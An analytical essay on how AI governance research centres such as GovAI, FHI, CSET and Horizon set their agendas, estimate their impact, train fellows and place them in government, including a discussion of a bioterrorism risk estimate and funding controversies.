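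The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes what happened next. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to negotiate at the United Nations. The consultants had deliberately left out how to punish violations, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on immediate punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council. Five days after he presented his plan in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and considering enforcement later. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side compromised, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

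In his 2020 essay, Dafoe concludes from this episode that the world needs experts on many global issues who can adapt their ideas to a particular negotiation and are trusted by the people taking part. In their 2021 paper, Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. American and Soviet interests clashed around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it once had. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. If this is right, better advisers would not have saved the plan, which makes the lesson in Dafoe's earlier essay harder to accept.

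They might have done some good on a smaller scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, persuaded many American officials that the United States would keep its monopoly for a long time. Dafoe points out that Groves could do this because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and the world's supplies of nuclear material. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. An independent expert with access to the same information could have given officials a more realistic idea of how long the monopoly would last.

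In 1991 the Soviet government was asking for help, and the United States had to give up only a small part of its defence budget. In 1946 the United States would have had to give up its monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet Union its chance to build one. The comparison suggests that good advice helps most when decision-makers already want roughly the right outcome but don't know how to reach it. A company that wants to test its models for dangerous capabilities may be in that position, but two governments that each believe they can win a race probably aren't.

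Two cases are too few to settle this, and nuclear weapons differ from AI in important ways. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead AI development. It is also harder for outsiders to check what an AI developer is doing, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has made the danger of AI obvious.

### Doubts about the model

It is hard to say what would count as evidence against Dafoe's model. If officials use a paper, the research worked. If they ignore it, the author still learned something, and if nobody ever asks for her advice, someone may ask one of her students. A supporter can fit both nuclear cases to the model by saying that the experts of 1991 had the right assets and those of 1946 did not.

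One reply is that the model is mainly a list of places to look for value, and that governments fund basic science on similarly loose grounds. Parts of the model can also be tested. A research centre could name the government offices it expects to ask its staff for advice within two years, then check whether they do. A funder could interview officials soon after a decision and ask whom they called and what they would have done without that advice. These checks would show whether anybody uses the assets, though they would not prove that the decisions were better.

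Funders can also use the model to justify supporting weak research. If four-fifths of the value lies outside the paper, a funder may keep excusing bad papers because their authors are promising.

Dafoe answers that producing good research may still be the best way to build the field. He compares this with government grants for basic science, which officials award mostly on the merits of the research, although the public case for them rests on by-products such as trained people and new businesses. His answer is convincing because the by-products depend on the quality of the research. People learn more from trying to solve a real problem than from perfunctory work, and officials who have read a careless report are unlikely to consult its author.

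But this means the 80% figure is not a good reason for funders to care less about papers. Suppose a project is worth 100 units, with 20 coming from readers of the paper and 80 from the advice its author later gives. If the paper had been poor, the 20 would have disappeared, and the 80 might have fallen to 30 because fewer people would have trusted the author. The paper's quality would then account for 70 of the 100 units.

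### If there is little time

The most serious problem is that assets take time to build. Carnegie started its programme eight years before the Soviet collapse. A graduate who joins the field today may need about as long to earn a minister's trust, and the most important decisions about AI may come sooner. GovAI's account of its work in 2025 describes a forecasting study which found that language models had already passed thresholds for biological capabilities that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

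The timing of a key decision can change how much of a grant's value comes from the paper it funds. Suppose a grant pays for a paper worth 20 units, and for other assets that grow steadily from nothing to 80 units over eight years. If the decision comes after eight years, the paper provides 20% of the value, as in Dafoe's estimate. If it comes after two years, the other assets have reached only 20 units, so the paper provides half the value and the whole grant is worth 40 units instead of 100.

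The calculation overstates the value of papers in one respect, because a paper about today's models may be out of date in a year, while its author can keep up with new ones. It also understates the value of field-building, because people who entered the field when the Yale group formed in 2016 have already had ten years to gain experience. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for training beginners much more than they weaken the case for paying experienced people to advise governments or recruiting people who are already senior in other fields.

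Dafoe anticipated part of this in a footnote, where he says that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and requires a written solution. His extreme example is drafting the constitution of an important new institution, though he thinks that even those drafters would rely heavily on knowledge they had never written down. He made his 80% estimate in 2020 for a young field, when few governments were asking for draft rules. A donor who accepted that estimate then should probably give written work a larger share now.

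### GovAI's mission in 2025

GovAI seems to have moved in that direction. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, its mission is to "help decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". Dafoe used similar wording in 2020, but wrote about how humanity could navigate the transition. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, explains that the centre began with a speculative belief that AI would transform the world in the coming decades. He thinks the transformation has now begun, so what matters is what decision-makers can do about it.

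GovAI pursues its mission by producing analysis and developing talent. The analysis is meant to inform institutions that often lack basic facts about what AI can do and which policies are open to them. This is largely the product model, and many of the centre's recent papers address narrow questions, such as what data governments need to track AI's effects on the economy. But in 2025 the staff also received more requests for expert advice from governments and from companies writing their safety policies, which is the kind of result Dafoe hoped credibility would bring.

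The talent work is closer to field-building. But whereas Dafoe wanted to enlarge a community of people who care about long-term questions in AI governance, Garfinkel presents training as a way to relieve a shortage of expertise inside key institutions, especially governments. For 2026, GovAI also planned a fellowship track for people with experience in areas such as communications, operations and fundraising, because the field needs more than researchers. GovAI does not estimate how much of its value comes from analysis and how much from talent, so its report is not evidence for or against the 80% figure.

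Dafoe and Garfinkel also differ in what they hope to achieve. Dafoe wrote mainly for longtermists and stressed existential risk. In his introduction to the annual report, Garfinkel mentions harms ranging from economic disruption to threats to national security, and wants valuable AI systems to spread quickly and widely. He doesn't mention extinction or future generations. The omission may only reflect a broader audience, but it makes it harder for a longtermist donor to tell how some of the work is supposed to help.

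For example, a GovAI study by Amelia Michael compared the cost of a large data centre in the United States with that of one in the United Arab Emirates. It found similar total costs, which suggests that American companies are going to the Emirates for other reasons, such as subsidies. Officials could use this finding immediately. It might reduce catastrophic risk by helping governments decide where the most powerful computers should be, or by making officials more likely to call GovAI when a dangerous model appears. Dafoe had the second kind of benefit in mind, which a donor would find very hard to check.

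## How research centres choose their questions

There are far more open questions about governing AI than people to work on them, so when GovAI's researchers compared data-centre costs, they had less time for other questions. Dafoe's 2018 agenda was an early attempt to lay out the open questions.

### Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters of questions and explains them by comparing AI governance to building a new city. The technical landscape covers what AI developers could build and when, much as a city planner needs to know the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers what companies, governments and the public want and how their aims clash, like the competing aims of a city's developers, residents and businesses. Ideal governance covers what everyone would build if they could cooperate, like the city's master plan.

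A treaty to limit dangerous AI would need research from all three clusters. Researchers would have to find out whether outsiders can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, because otherwise no country could check what the others are doing. They would also have to work out when a government would rather take control of its AI companies than sign. Negotiators would need a long-term plan that powerful countries could accept. Dafoe wanted to build the right principles into institutions early, while the stakes were still fairly low.

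He gives priority to the technical question of whether AI will gain many powerful abilities at about the same time, because the answer could make other questions pointless. If it will, studying which ability will arrive first is of little use. This could happen if progress depends on whichever input is scarcest. Suppose progress equals min(X, Y, Z), where the inputs might be algorithms, data and computing power. If X = 0 and Y = Z = 1, progress is 0. A breakthrough that raises X to 1 then raises progress to 1 in a single step, without warning to anyone who had watched only the results.

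Dafoe deliberately does not rank the other questions. He advises researchers to look for important, tractable and neglected questions that suit their skills, and adds that the simplest rule may be to start with whatever interests them most. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he also advised newcomers not to hunt for the single most neglected problem.

This is good advice for one person, but it leaves the field's mix of topics to chance. If most newcomers have studied international relations, the field will produce a lot of research on treaties and little on labour markets. Whoever hires the researchers has to make the choice Dafoe left open.

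In slides for a later talk, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth cluster, policy, which covers turning long-term goals into concrete near-term action. Much of GovAI's current work falls into this cluster.

### Three views of what AI will be like

Which questions look important also depends on what a researcher expects AI to become. Dafoe's 2020 essay describes three perspectives on this.

From the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is one or a few AI agents that are vastly more capable than people, perhaps because AI starts to improve itself quickly. A handful of developers would then matter more than anyone else, so research should help them become safer and stop them racing each other. It should also work out who would control such a system and how they should share its benefits, a problem Dafoe calls constitution design.

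On the ecology perspective, the world will contain many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. People could lose their place in the economy without any single system taking over, as in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Eric Drexler, who worked at FHI, thinks a world of many narrow services is more likely than a single general superintelligence, and would be easier to make safe. A researcher who agrees has reason to study how AI systems interact and how competition between them affects human values.

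The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. On this view, even fairly ordinary AI can be dangerous. For example, better sensors and image analysis might let one country find another's nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. To study this, a centre needs expertise in nuclear deterrence more than in neural networks.

At a centre with ten researchers, a director who is nearly certain of the superintelligence perspective might assign eight to study the leading AI companies and two to everything else. A director who favours the general-purpose view might reverse those numbers and hire economists, military strategists and competition lawyers.

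Dafoe wants a broad research portfolio, partly because the perspectives are compatible. He also argues that indirect causes of existential risk can matter as much as direct ones, just as reducing smoking can do more against cancer than chemotherapy. He wants the field to have links to computer science, social science and government rather than work in isolation.

He acknowledges that breadth makes it harder to set priorities. Almost anything that weakens democracies or increases international tension could raise existential risk a little. That reasoning can justify a study of data-centre costs, but also nearly any other study in social science. To be useful, it needs an estimate of how much each indirect cause matters.

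### Problems, options and proposals

Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* divides the field more by the purpose of the research than by its subject. Problem-clarifying work investigates when advanced AI might arrive, how it could cause harm, who is likely to build it and what stands in the way of governing it. Option-identifying work looks at who could act, what powers they have and how others might persuade them to use those powers. Prescriptive work recommends particular policies, such as licensing or a pause in development.

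Research on computer chips shows how different kinds of work fit together. One researcher might estimate how much computing power a dangerous model needs and who has that much. Another might find that cloud companies could identify the customers who rent it. A third might then draft a law requiring these companies to report them to the government.

In 2023, Maas found that most research aimed directly at the governance of advanced AI tried to clarify the problem, and that there was less organised work on concrete proposals. Maas estimated that the review covered at best about 70% of the research, because much of it was unpublished. But GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, also wrote in its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) that concrete proposals were in short supply, even though governments and companies felt pressure to act.

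### GovAI's workstreams

GovAI has grown quickly since then. According to its report on 2025, it ended the year with 40 full-time staff, including people in visiting positions, up from around 30. Its research team grew from 11 to 17. Spending almost doubled to $11.9 million, of which about 60% went on staff, 20% on offices and equipment, and 20% on contractors, events, travel and similar costs. This total includes the fellowships, so the research alone costs less.

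The centre organised its research in 2025 mainly into six workstreams. It singled out four of them for continued investment in 2026.

| Workstream | Example from 2025 | Focus for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | How outsiders could check that AI companies follow their own safety frameworks | Helping companies comply with new laws, including through audits |
| Threat modelling | The risk that AI helps a lone attacker start an epidemic | Attacks on the electrical grid, cybercrime, computer worms, chemical attacks |
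| US policy | Data-centre costs in the United States and the Emirates | The federal AI Action Plan, workforce policy, competitiveness |
| Economics of AI | The share of work tasks at American companies that language models could affect | Tracking effects on jobs and what helps workers cope |
| Regulatory design | How many models will pass various compute thresholds by 2028 | Not singled out |
| Agent governance | Shared systems that tie an AI agent to an accountable user | Not singled out |

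GovAI also planned to start work on how governments and armies use AI, on the automation of AI research, on AI and economic growth, and on society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

Some of these choices come from the researchers. Seasonal fellows pick their own projects, and the threat-modelling team began with one researcher, Luca Righetti. Managers also try to guess what officials will want to know. In 2023 GovAI hired Sam Manning as its first staff researcher on the automation of work, expecting the topic to become more important. Two years later, the AI Action Plan assigned the US Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on jobs, and Manning could advise on how to do it.

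Requests from companies and governments also influence which questions research centres study, as do new laws. The European Commission's research service, for example, has asked GovAI for its opinion on what the EU's AI Act covers. GovAI expects much of its risk-management work in 2026 to deal with how companies can meet legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. That includes how they should assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and how far a competitor's release of a dangerous model should affect their own precautions.

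Funders also have preferences. Coefficient Giving, for example, lists the subjects it wants to fund in its calls for proposals. GovAI's 2025 report lists Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters, but doesn't include how much each gave or whether any of them tied its money to a subject, so it isn't enough to determine how strongly funders influence the agenda.

The research that has come out of all these pressures looks quite different from what Dafoe had in mind in 2018. He thought AI's effect on international security was potentially the most important part of AI politics. GovAI lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for 2025, and none of their titles mentions war or an arms race. Only one, on sharing AI's benefits between countries, is clearly close to ideal governance. Titles are a crude guide, and the planned work on military uses would cover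 some of what is missing. Still, most of GovAI's agenda now concerns decisions that companies and officials face within a few years.

### One estimate in detail

Righetti (2025) explains in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* how he estimated the risk that AI helps a lone attacker or very small group start an epidemic.

He imagines a controlled trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%. He also assumes that AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory. He then estimates five quantities for three groups of people and multiplies them. In the table, an arrow marks a number that changes once AI has these abilities but before anyone adds new safeguards.

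| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would get through without being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
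| Resulting yearly risk | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The last row follows from multiplying the others. It adds up to 0.16% without the new AI abilities and 1.1% with them, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti gets from simulations. (His tables label the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his totals come out only if it is the share who succeed, which is how he describes it elsewhere.)

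In the calculation, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. AI adds risk mainly through science graduates, who then account for about 60% of the total because there are so many of them.

It also shows that about two-thirds of the added risk comes from effects that the trial would not measure. If the only change were that 11% of science graduates could make a virus, the total would rise from 0.16% to about 0.5%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups and that easier attacks would tempt more people to try. These are reasonable guesses, and they account for the rest of the increase.

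To estimate deaths, Righetti adds a sixth quantity, the number of people an epidemic would kill. He puts the average at about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. His estimate then rises from 2,000 deaths a year to 14,000. The 2,000 figure is lower than the 3,750 produced by multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million because he reports the median of his simulations, and a few far worse epidemics raise the average above the median. A government that wants to compare expected costs and benefits should use the average.

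Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without the new abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them, so the ranges overlap. If AI could also help discover new viruses, his central estimate would rise to about 50,000 deaths a year.

Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed a draft in March and April 2025 and made their own estimates. Righetti chose experts who had disagreed in print, advised all the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task, and paid the experts $1,000 each and the forecasters $400. The reviewers' combined median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1% without the new abilities and 0.6% with them. The web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the same figures as the author's own conclusion.

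Given the wide ranges, these figures are fairly close to his. But the experts' median for yearly deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, a much smaller increase than his. Some reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap. The reviewers had also read his reasoning before they answered, which probably pulled their numbers towards his. He accepts this drawback and points to a larger survey, whose participants had not seen his estimates, as a complement.

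The report is still useful because people who disagree can use it to find which number they disagree about. Righetti concludes that abilities like these would justify specific safeguards but not an overreaction, and compares such safeguards to making seatbelts compulsory instead of banning cars. He also warns that he has studied only one kind of attack. A decision about a model would also have to consider anthrax, chemical weapons and better-equipped groups.

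### What the host institution allows

This kind of work requires someone who can combine biology, forecasting and security policy, and a university department may find such a person hard to hire. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, although its research included AI, biology and economics.

Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* quotes a former assistant director, Niel Bowerman, who says that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy wanted widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. University rules also sometimes determined which research took place. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI's Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the extension never happened because the university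 found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

FHI's own conduct made matters worse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, says being uncooperative repeatedly did it serious harm. It once bought a SIM card for a guest, forgot to cancel it and left the faculty with the monthly bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its research scholars programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom, the director, had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg also admits that FHI put too little effort into those relations. When FHI got Open Philanthropy to ask the vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, the request was badly received.

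In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. By his account, the university later said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Staff had discussed moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name.

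GovAI left in 2021, the year after the hiring freeze began. At first its fiscal sponsor was Effective Ventures, a charity that provided the legal structure for its work. GovAI planned to leave Effective Ventures in 2024, and 2025 was its first full year as an independent organisation. It moved its main office from Oxford to London that April and began running fellowships in Washington.

Independence let GovAI grow faster than FHI could. By mid-2022, about a year after GovAI left, FHI had shrunk to its size of five years earlier. But a centre without a university has to pay for its own offices, lawyers and accountants, and it can't rely on a host if donors lose interest.

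Researchers also study AI governance inside the University of Oxford, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its directors are Robert Trager, who studies international relations, and Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning. The Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) lists technical methods for governance, international standards and training among the initiative's activities. It claims that the initiative has influenced debates in the United Nations, the EU, Britain and the United States, but offers little evidence of what changed as a result. James Martin, whose money helped start FHI, also funded the school's founding. This suggests that FHI's troubles had more to do with its relationship with one faculty than with Oxford as a whole. The Global Priorities Institute, whose work looked more like ordinary academic research, was still part of that faculty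 when Ough wrote in 2024.

Two centres at Cambridge study AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also covers other dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh now runs a programme on AI at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. That is $11 million a year, close to what GovAI spent in 2025 after nearly a decade of growth. This unusually secure funding let CSET's founders hire a large team without first finding a funder for each project. They chose subjects that security officials in Washington already cared about, such as computer chips and China's AI industry, and CSET's research later influenced American export controls.

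The same people often advise several centres, so centres with different hosts may still have similar ideas. GovAI's five-member board includes CSET's interim director Helen Toner, Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Toby Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin initiative.

### When centres fear different things

Other organisations start from different views of the danger, and these views shape their agendas more than their locations do. The Institute for Law & AI mostly employs lawyers, who study what existing law allows and how new rules could work. This focus makes sense if courts, regulators and legislatures will still be able to influence what happens. Forethought expects AI to advance very quickly and worries about who will hold power afterwards, so it studies seizures of power alongside digital rights and space.

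The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, holds the most pessimistic version of the superintelligence perspective. Its leaders believe that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will probably kill everyone. MIRI's technical governance team therefore studies how countries could halt the development of the most capable AI and check that nobody is cheating.

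Suppose a company announced that its newest model could do most of the work of the company's researchers. A lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI might look for an agency with the power to inspect the model. Someone at Forethought might ask how to stop the company's chief executive from using it to take over a government. MIRI's team would want to know how to shut down this project and all similar ones. GovAI's risk-management researchers might ask whether the company's safety framework covered such a model and whether outsiders could check that the company was following it.

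All four could be useful, but their recommendations may conflict. A legal regime that makes advanced AI seem well regulated could weaken support for the halt that MIRI wants. Better legal research won't settle that disagreement, because it depends largely on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. A halt that depends on a powerful international authority could also create the concentration of power that Forethought fears, though more research on how to design such an authority might narrow that disagreement.

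### Do agendas follow the money and the news?

Critics who say that funders set the agenda have some evidence. FHI had to do research on insurance in its early years because Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid part of its costs. Dafoe wrote his 2018 agenda partly for philanthropists, and in it he thanked Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for their contributions. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to FHI that same year. Righetti worked at Open Philanthropy before he joined GovAI.

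None of this proves that the funder chose the questions. Researchers routinely thank people for comments, and in a small field many of them will have worked for a funder. FHI's ideas also came before most of its money, since *Superintelligence* appeared before the large donations from Musk and Open Philanthropy. As FHI became better known, it attracted money with fewer conditions, which gave its researchers more freedom than Amlin's funding had. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on subject is worth more than a larger sum.

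A funder can shape a field without giving orders. If it mostly supports people who already share its view of the danger, researchers with other views may never get a job developing them. Sandberg thinks that if FHI had an intellectual failing, it was probably that its members shared a picture of the future that needed more constant challenge. He hopes for more institutes with different ways of thinking. The differences between Forethought, MIRI and the Institute for Law & AI show that the field has some variety, although all three take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously.

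One complaint is that researchers follow the news, writing about whatever officials discussed last month. GovAI's output in 2025 partly supports this, since it included work on the EU's new rules, the AI Action Plan and an AI summit in Paris. Sandberg's advice from FHI, by contrast, is to write about subjects before they become fashionable and to stay with them.

GovAI can reply that an official who needs an answer in two weeks gets a good one only if somebody began the work much earlier, so research that seems to follow the news may have started before it. Examples include Manning's research on jobs and GovAI's 2023 report on the risks and benefits of releasing powerful models openly, which came out as governments in the United States, Britain and the EU were starting to debate the question.

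This reply holds only as long as the centre keeps starting projects that nobody has asked for. Requests from officials and companies are urgent and flattering, and answering them gives a centre something to show its donors, so they can easily crowd out work like Manning's. A donor worried about this could ask GovAI how much of its researchers' time goes to questions that no government or company has yet raised.

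## Training people and placing them in government and companies

Research centres also train people for jobs elsewhere. In 2025 GovAI took 81 people through its three-month fellowship, several times the number of researchers it had. If Dafoe is right that most of the field's value lies in its people, programmes like this should account for much of that value.

### From application to job

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* describes a four-stage selection process for the London programme. Applicants start with a written submission. Those who get through take an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, and the best of them do a paid remote work test. The last stage is an interview. GovAI doesn't require any particular degree. It looks for clear writing and reasoning, useful knowledge, good judgement about which research is worth doing, and a serious interest in a career in AI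 governance.

Fellows get £12,000 and help with travel costs. They spend two weeks exploring the field, then choose a research question with a supervisor, whom they meet weekly. The result can be anything from a journal article to a blog post. They also attend seminars, question experts, and get advice on what job to look for next.

Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, according to GovAI, so about one in 220 led to a place in 2025. GovAI also added a third yearly cohort, its first in Washington. The figure of 81 fellows comes from the report's chapter on training. Garfinkel's introduction to the same report gives 74, and the report doesn't explain the difference. But 81 is probably right, because it fits the other numbers. GovAI calls it a 125% increase on the year before, which gives exactly 36 fellows in 2024, and describes its plan for around 100 fellows in 2026 as growth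 of nearly 25%. From 74, that would be growth of 35%.

About 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ends. Most of the others are studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields, including technical AI safety. The 60% figure covers only earlier, smaller cohorts, because no 2025 fellow had been out of the programme for a year when GovAI wrote the report. The rate may fall now that the intake has more than doubled, unless the number of jobs grows as quickly.

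### Two programmes in Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that places experts on AI and biotechnology in government offices and think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot describes the process in a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking, then talk to offices that might host them. If both sides agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there for a year or two. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates $70,000. Horizon pays much less than technology companies do because it wants people who will stay on afterwards at a government salary.

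TechCongress is older than Horizon, covers technology in general and places people only in Congress. It had placed 140 people by early 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026. Horizon says in a job advert that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and another 35 in 2026.

| | GovAI | Horizon | TechCongress |
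|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 months | 1 to 2 years | 1 year |
| What fellows do | Their own research | Work in government or a think tank | Work in a congressional office |
| Latest intake | 81 (2025) | 35 (2026) | 15 (2026) |
| Reported result | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles a year later | 100% placed, and a large majority stay in policy and public service | Two-thirds move into public service or non-profits |

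The results in the last row measure different things. Horizon's 100% is the share of fellows who found an office to work in during the fellowship, which is relatively easy because the office gets an expert without paying for one. GovAI's 60% measures a later stage, when someone else usually has to pay the salary, so a high rate is harder to reach.

### Who would have come anyway

Even a placement rate measured years later would not show what a programme had achieved. Every programme tries to pick people who will do well in the field, and many of them would have entered it without help. GovAI wants applicants who are serious about AI governance and expects the best ones to have relevant study or work experience. Horizon wants people who would accept government pay for years. These criteria are sensible, but they favour people who were already likely to enter the field.

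How much a fellowship changes someone's career can vary. Roll Call interviewed two TechCongress fellows, and the program probably changed Victoria Houed's career more than Lars Erik Schonander's. Schonander already worked for a technology policy non-profit and briefed congressional staff before his fellowship, though he says the year taught him how Congress makes policy. Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection. She ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House and later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department.

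Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows and other people in Washington for *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation from when Horizon had placed just over 50 people. Every fellow they spoke to said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of Horizon's influence, but people tend to be generous about a programme that paid them, and they may not know what they would otherwise have done. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

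Zwetsloot has a better argument. While recruiting for CSET in 2019, he met people who knew a lot about AI but nothing about policy, and found them risky to hire. It was easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. If other employers thought the same way, many engineers could not have entered the field on their own, and a fellowship for them would make more difference than one for policy graduates.

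### Cost per additional person

In an invented example, two programmes each spend $2 million a year on 40 fellows. One takes people finishing degrees in technology policy, and the other mid-career engineers.

| | Policy graduates | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the field a year later | 36 (90%) | 16 (40%) |
| Would have been there anyway | 32 | 4 |
| Additional people | 4 | 12 |
| Cost per person placed | $56,000 | $125,000 |
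| Cost per additional person | $500,000 | $167,000 |

A donor who looked only at placement rates would fund the policy graduates, although the engineers' programme brings in three times as many additional people for the same money. In general,

cost per additional person = C / (N × p × (1 − s)),

where C is the programme's cost, N the number of fellows, p the placement rate and s the share of those placed who would have come regardless. When s is high, small errors in it matter a great deal. If 34 of the 36 policy graduates would have come anyway, instead of 32, the cost per additional person doubles to $1 million.

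The formula leaves out several things. A fellowship may bring someone into the field two years sooner or make them better at the job. But a fellow may take a job that an almost equally good candidate would have filled, so the field gains only the difference between the two. A programme like Horizon's also produces a year or two of work in a government office, whatever the fellow does next.

Actual figures for the formula are hard to find. GovAI doesn't report what its fellowships cost. Stipends for 81 people at the 2026 London rate would come to just under £1 million, but staff, offices and supervisors' time would add a lot to that. In 2023, salary alone was $105,000 a year for most Horizon fellows. Nobody knows what share of them would have entered the field anyway, but if it was half, each additional person cost at least $210,000.

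### A study that would settle it

The best way to find out would be for GovAI to accept its strongest finalists as usual, then draw lots among those close to the cut-off. Researchers would follow the winners and losers for, say, five years and record what jobs they had. A panel that didn't know who had won could judge how useful those jobs were. GovAI would lose little by doing this, since it probably can't tell candidates near the cut-off apart very well. The lottery would also measure the effect on the people a bigger grant would let in, which a donor needs to know when deciding whether to fund expansion.

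The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose that 60% of lottery winners and 40% of losers end up in the field. With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out that the fellowship had no effect. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 14 points, which is narrow enough. To reach that size, GovAI would have to repeat the lottery for several years or run the study jointly with other programmes.

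Some losers would join another fellowship, so the study would partly measure how much better GovAI is than the alternatives. And if a winner took a job that a loser would otherwise have got, the gap between the groups would grow without the field gaining anyone. Researchers could check for this by asking employers whom they would have hired instead.

A cheaper study would compare past finalists who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. GovAI has already built a database of what its alumni did next, but it would have to add the finalists it turned down.

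### The dispute over fellows in Congress

Placing people in government also raises the question of whose interests they serve. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The story was largely about Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had incubated and given almost $3 million for its 2022 fellows.

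*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune column, summarised Politico's findings. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was leading Congress's work on AI with three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a related area. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees that were helping to write AI rules. This was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in government.

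Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies, including a $30 million commitment to OpenAI in 2017. Critics also feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now, and Lazzaro called the influence covert.

These complaints aren't very consistent. Blumenthal's committee had recently announced plans to license AI, which is an odd result if the fellows were there to protect the industry. A critic could reply that big companies can afford a licence and small competitors can't. But the worry about disclosure applies whichever policies the fellows favoured, because voters should be able to find out who pays the people drafting bills.

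Zwetsloot replied the following month, in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, that he had run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and their host offices decide what to work on. Horizon turns down donors who seem to want particular policies in return. As for fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

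This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows instructions, and the reports contain no evidence that it did. It is a weaker answer to the concern about selection. If Horizon mostly attracts people who already worry about the same risks as its main donor, they would bring those concerns to their work without being instructed to. Horizon could test this by asking new fellows about their policy views and comparing their answers with those of other congressional staff.

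Horizon now publishes a list of its fellows, and it has more donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a tally of American tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which largely pass on money from donors whose names don't have to appear in the filings. Horizon therefore depends less on one donor than it did in 2022, but outsiders can't tell where nearly half of the money came from. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money.

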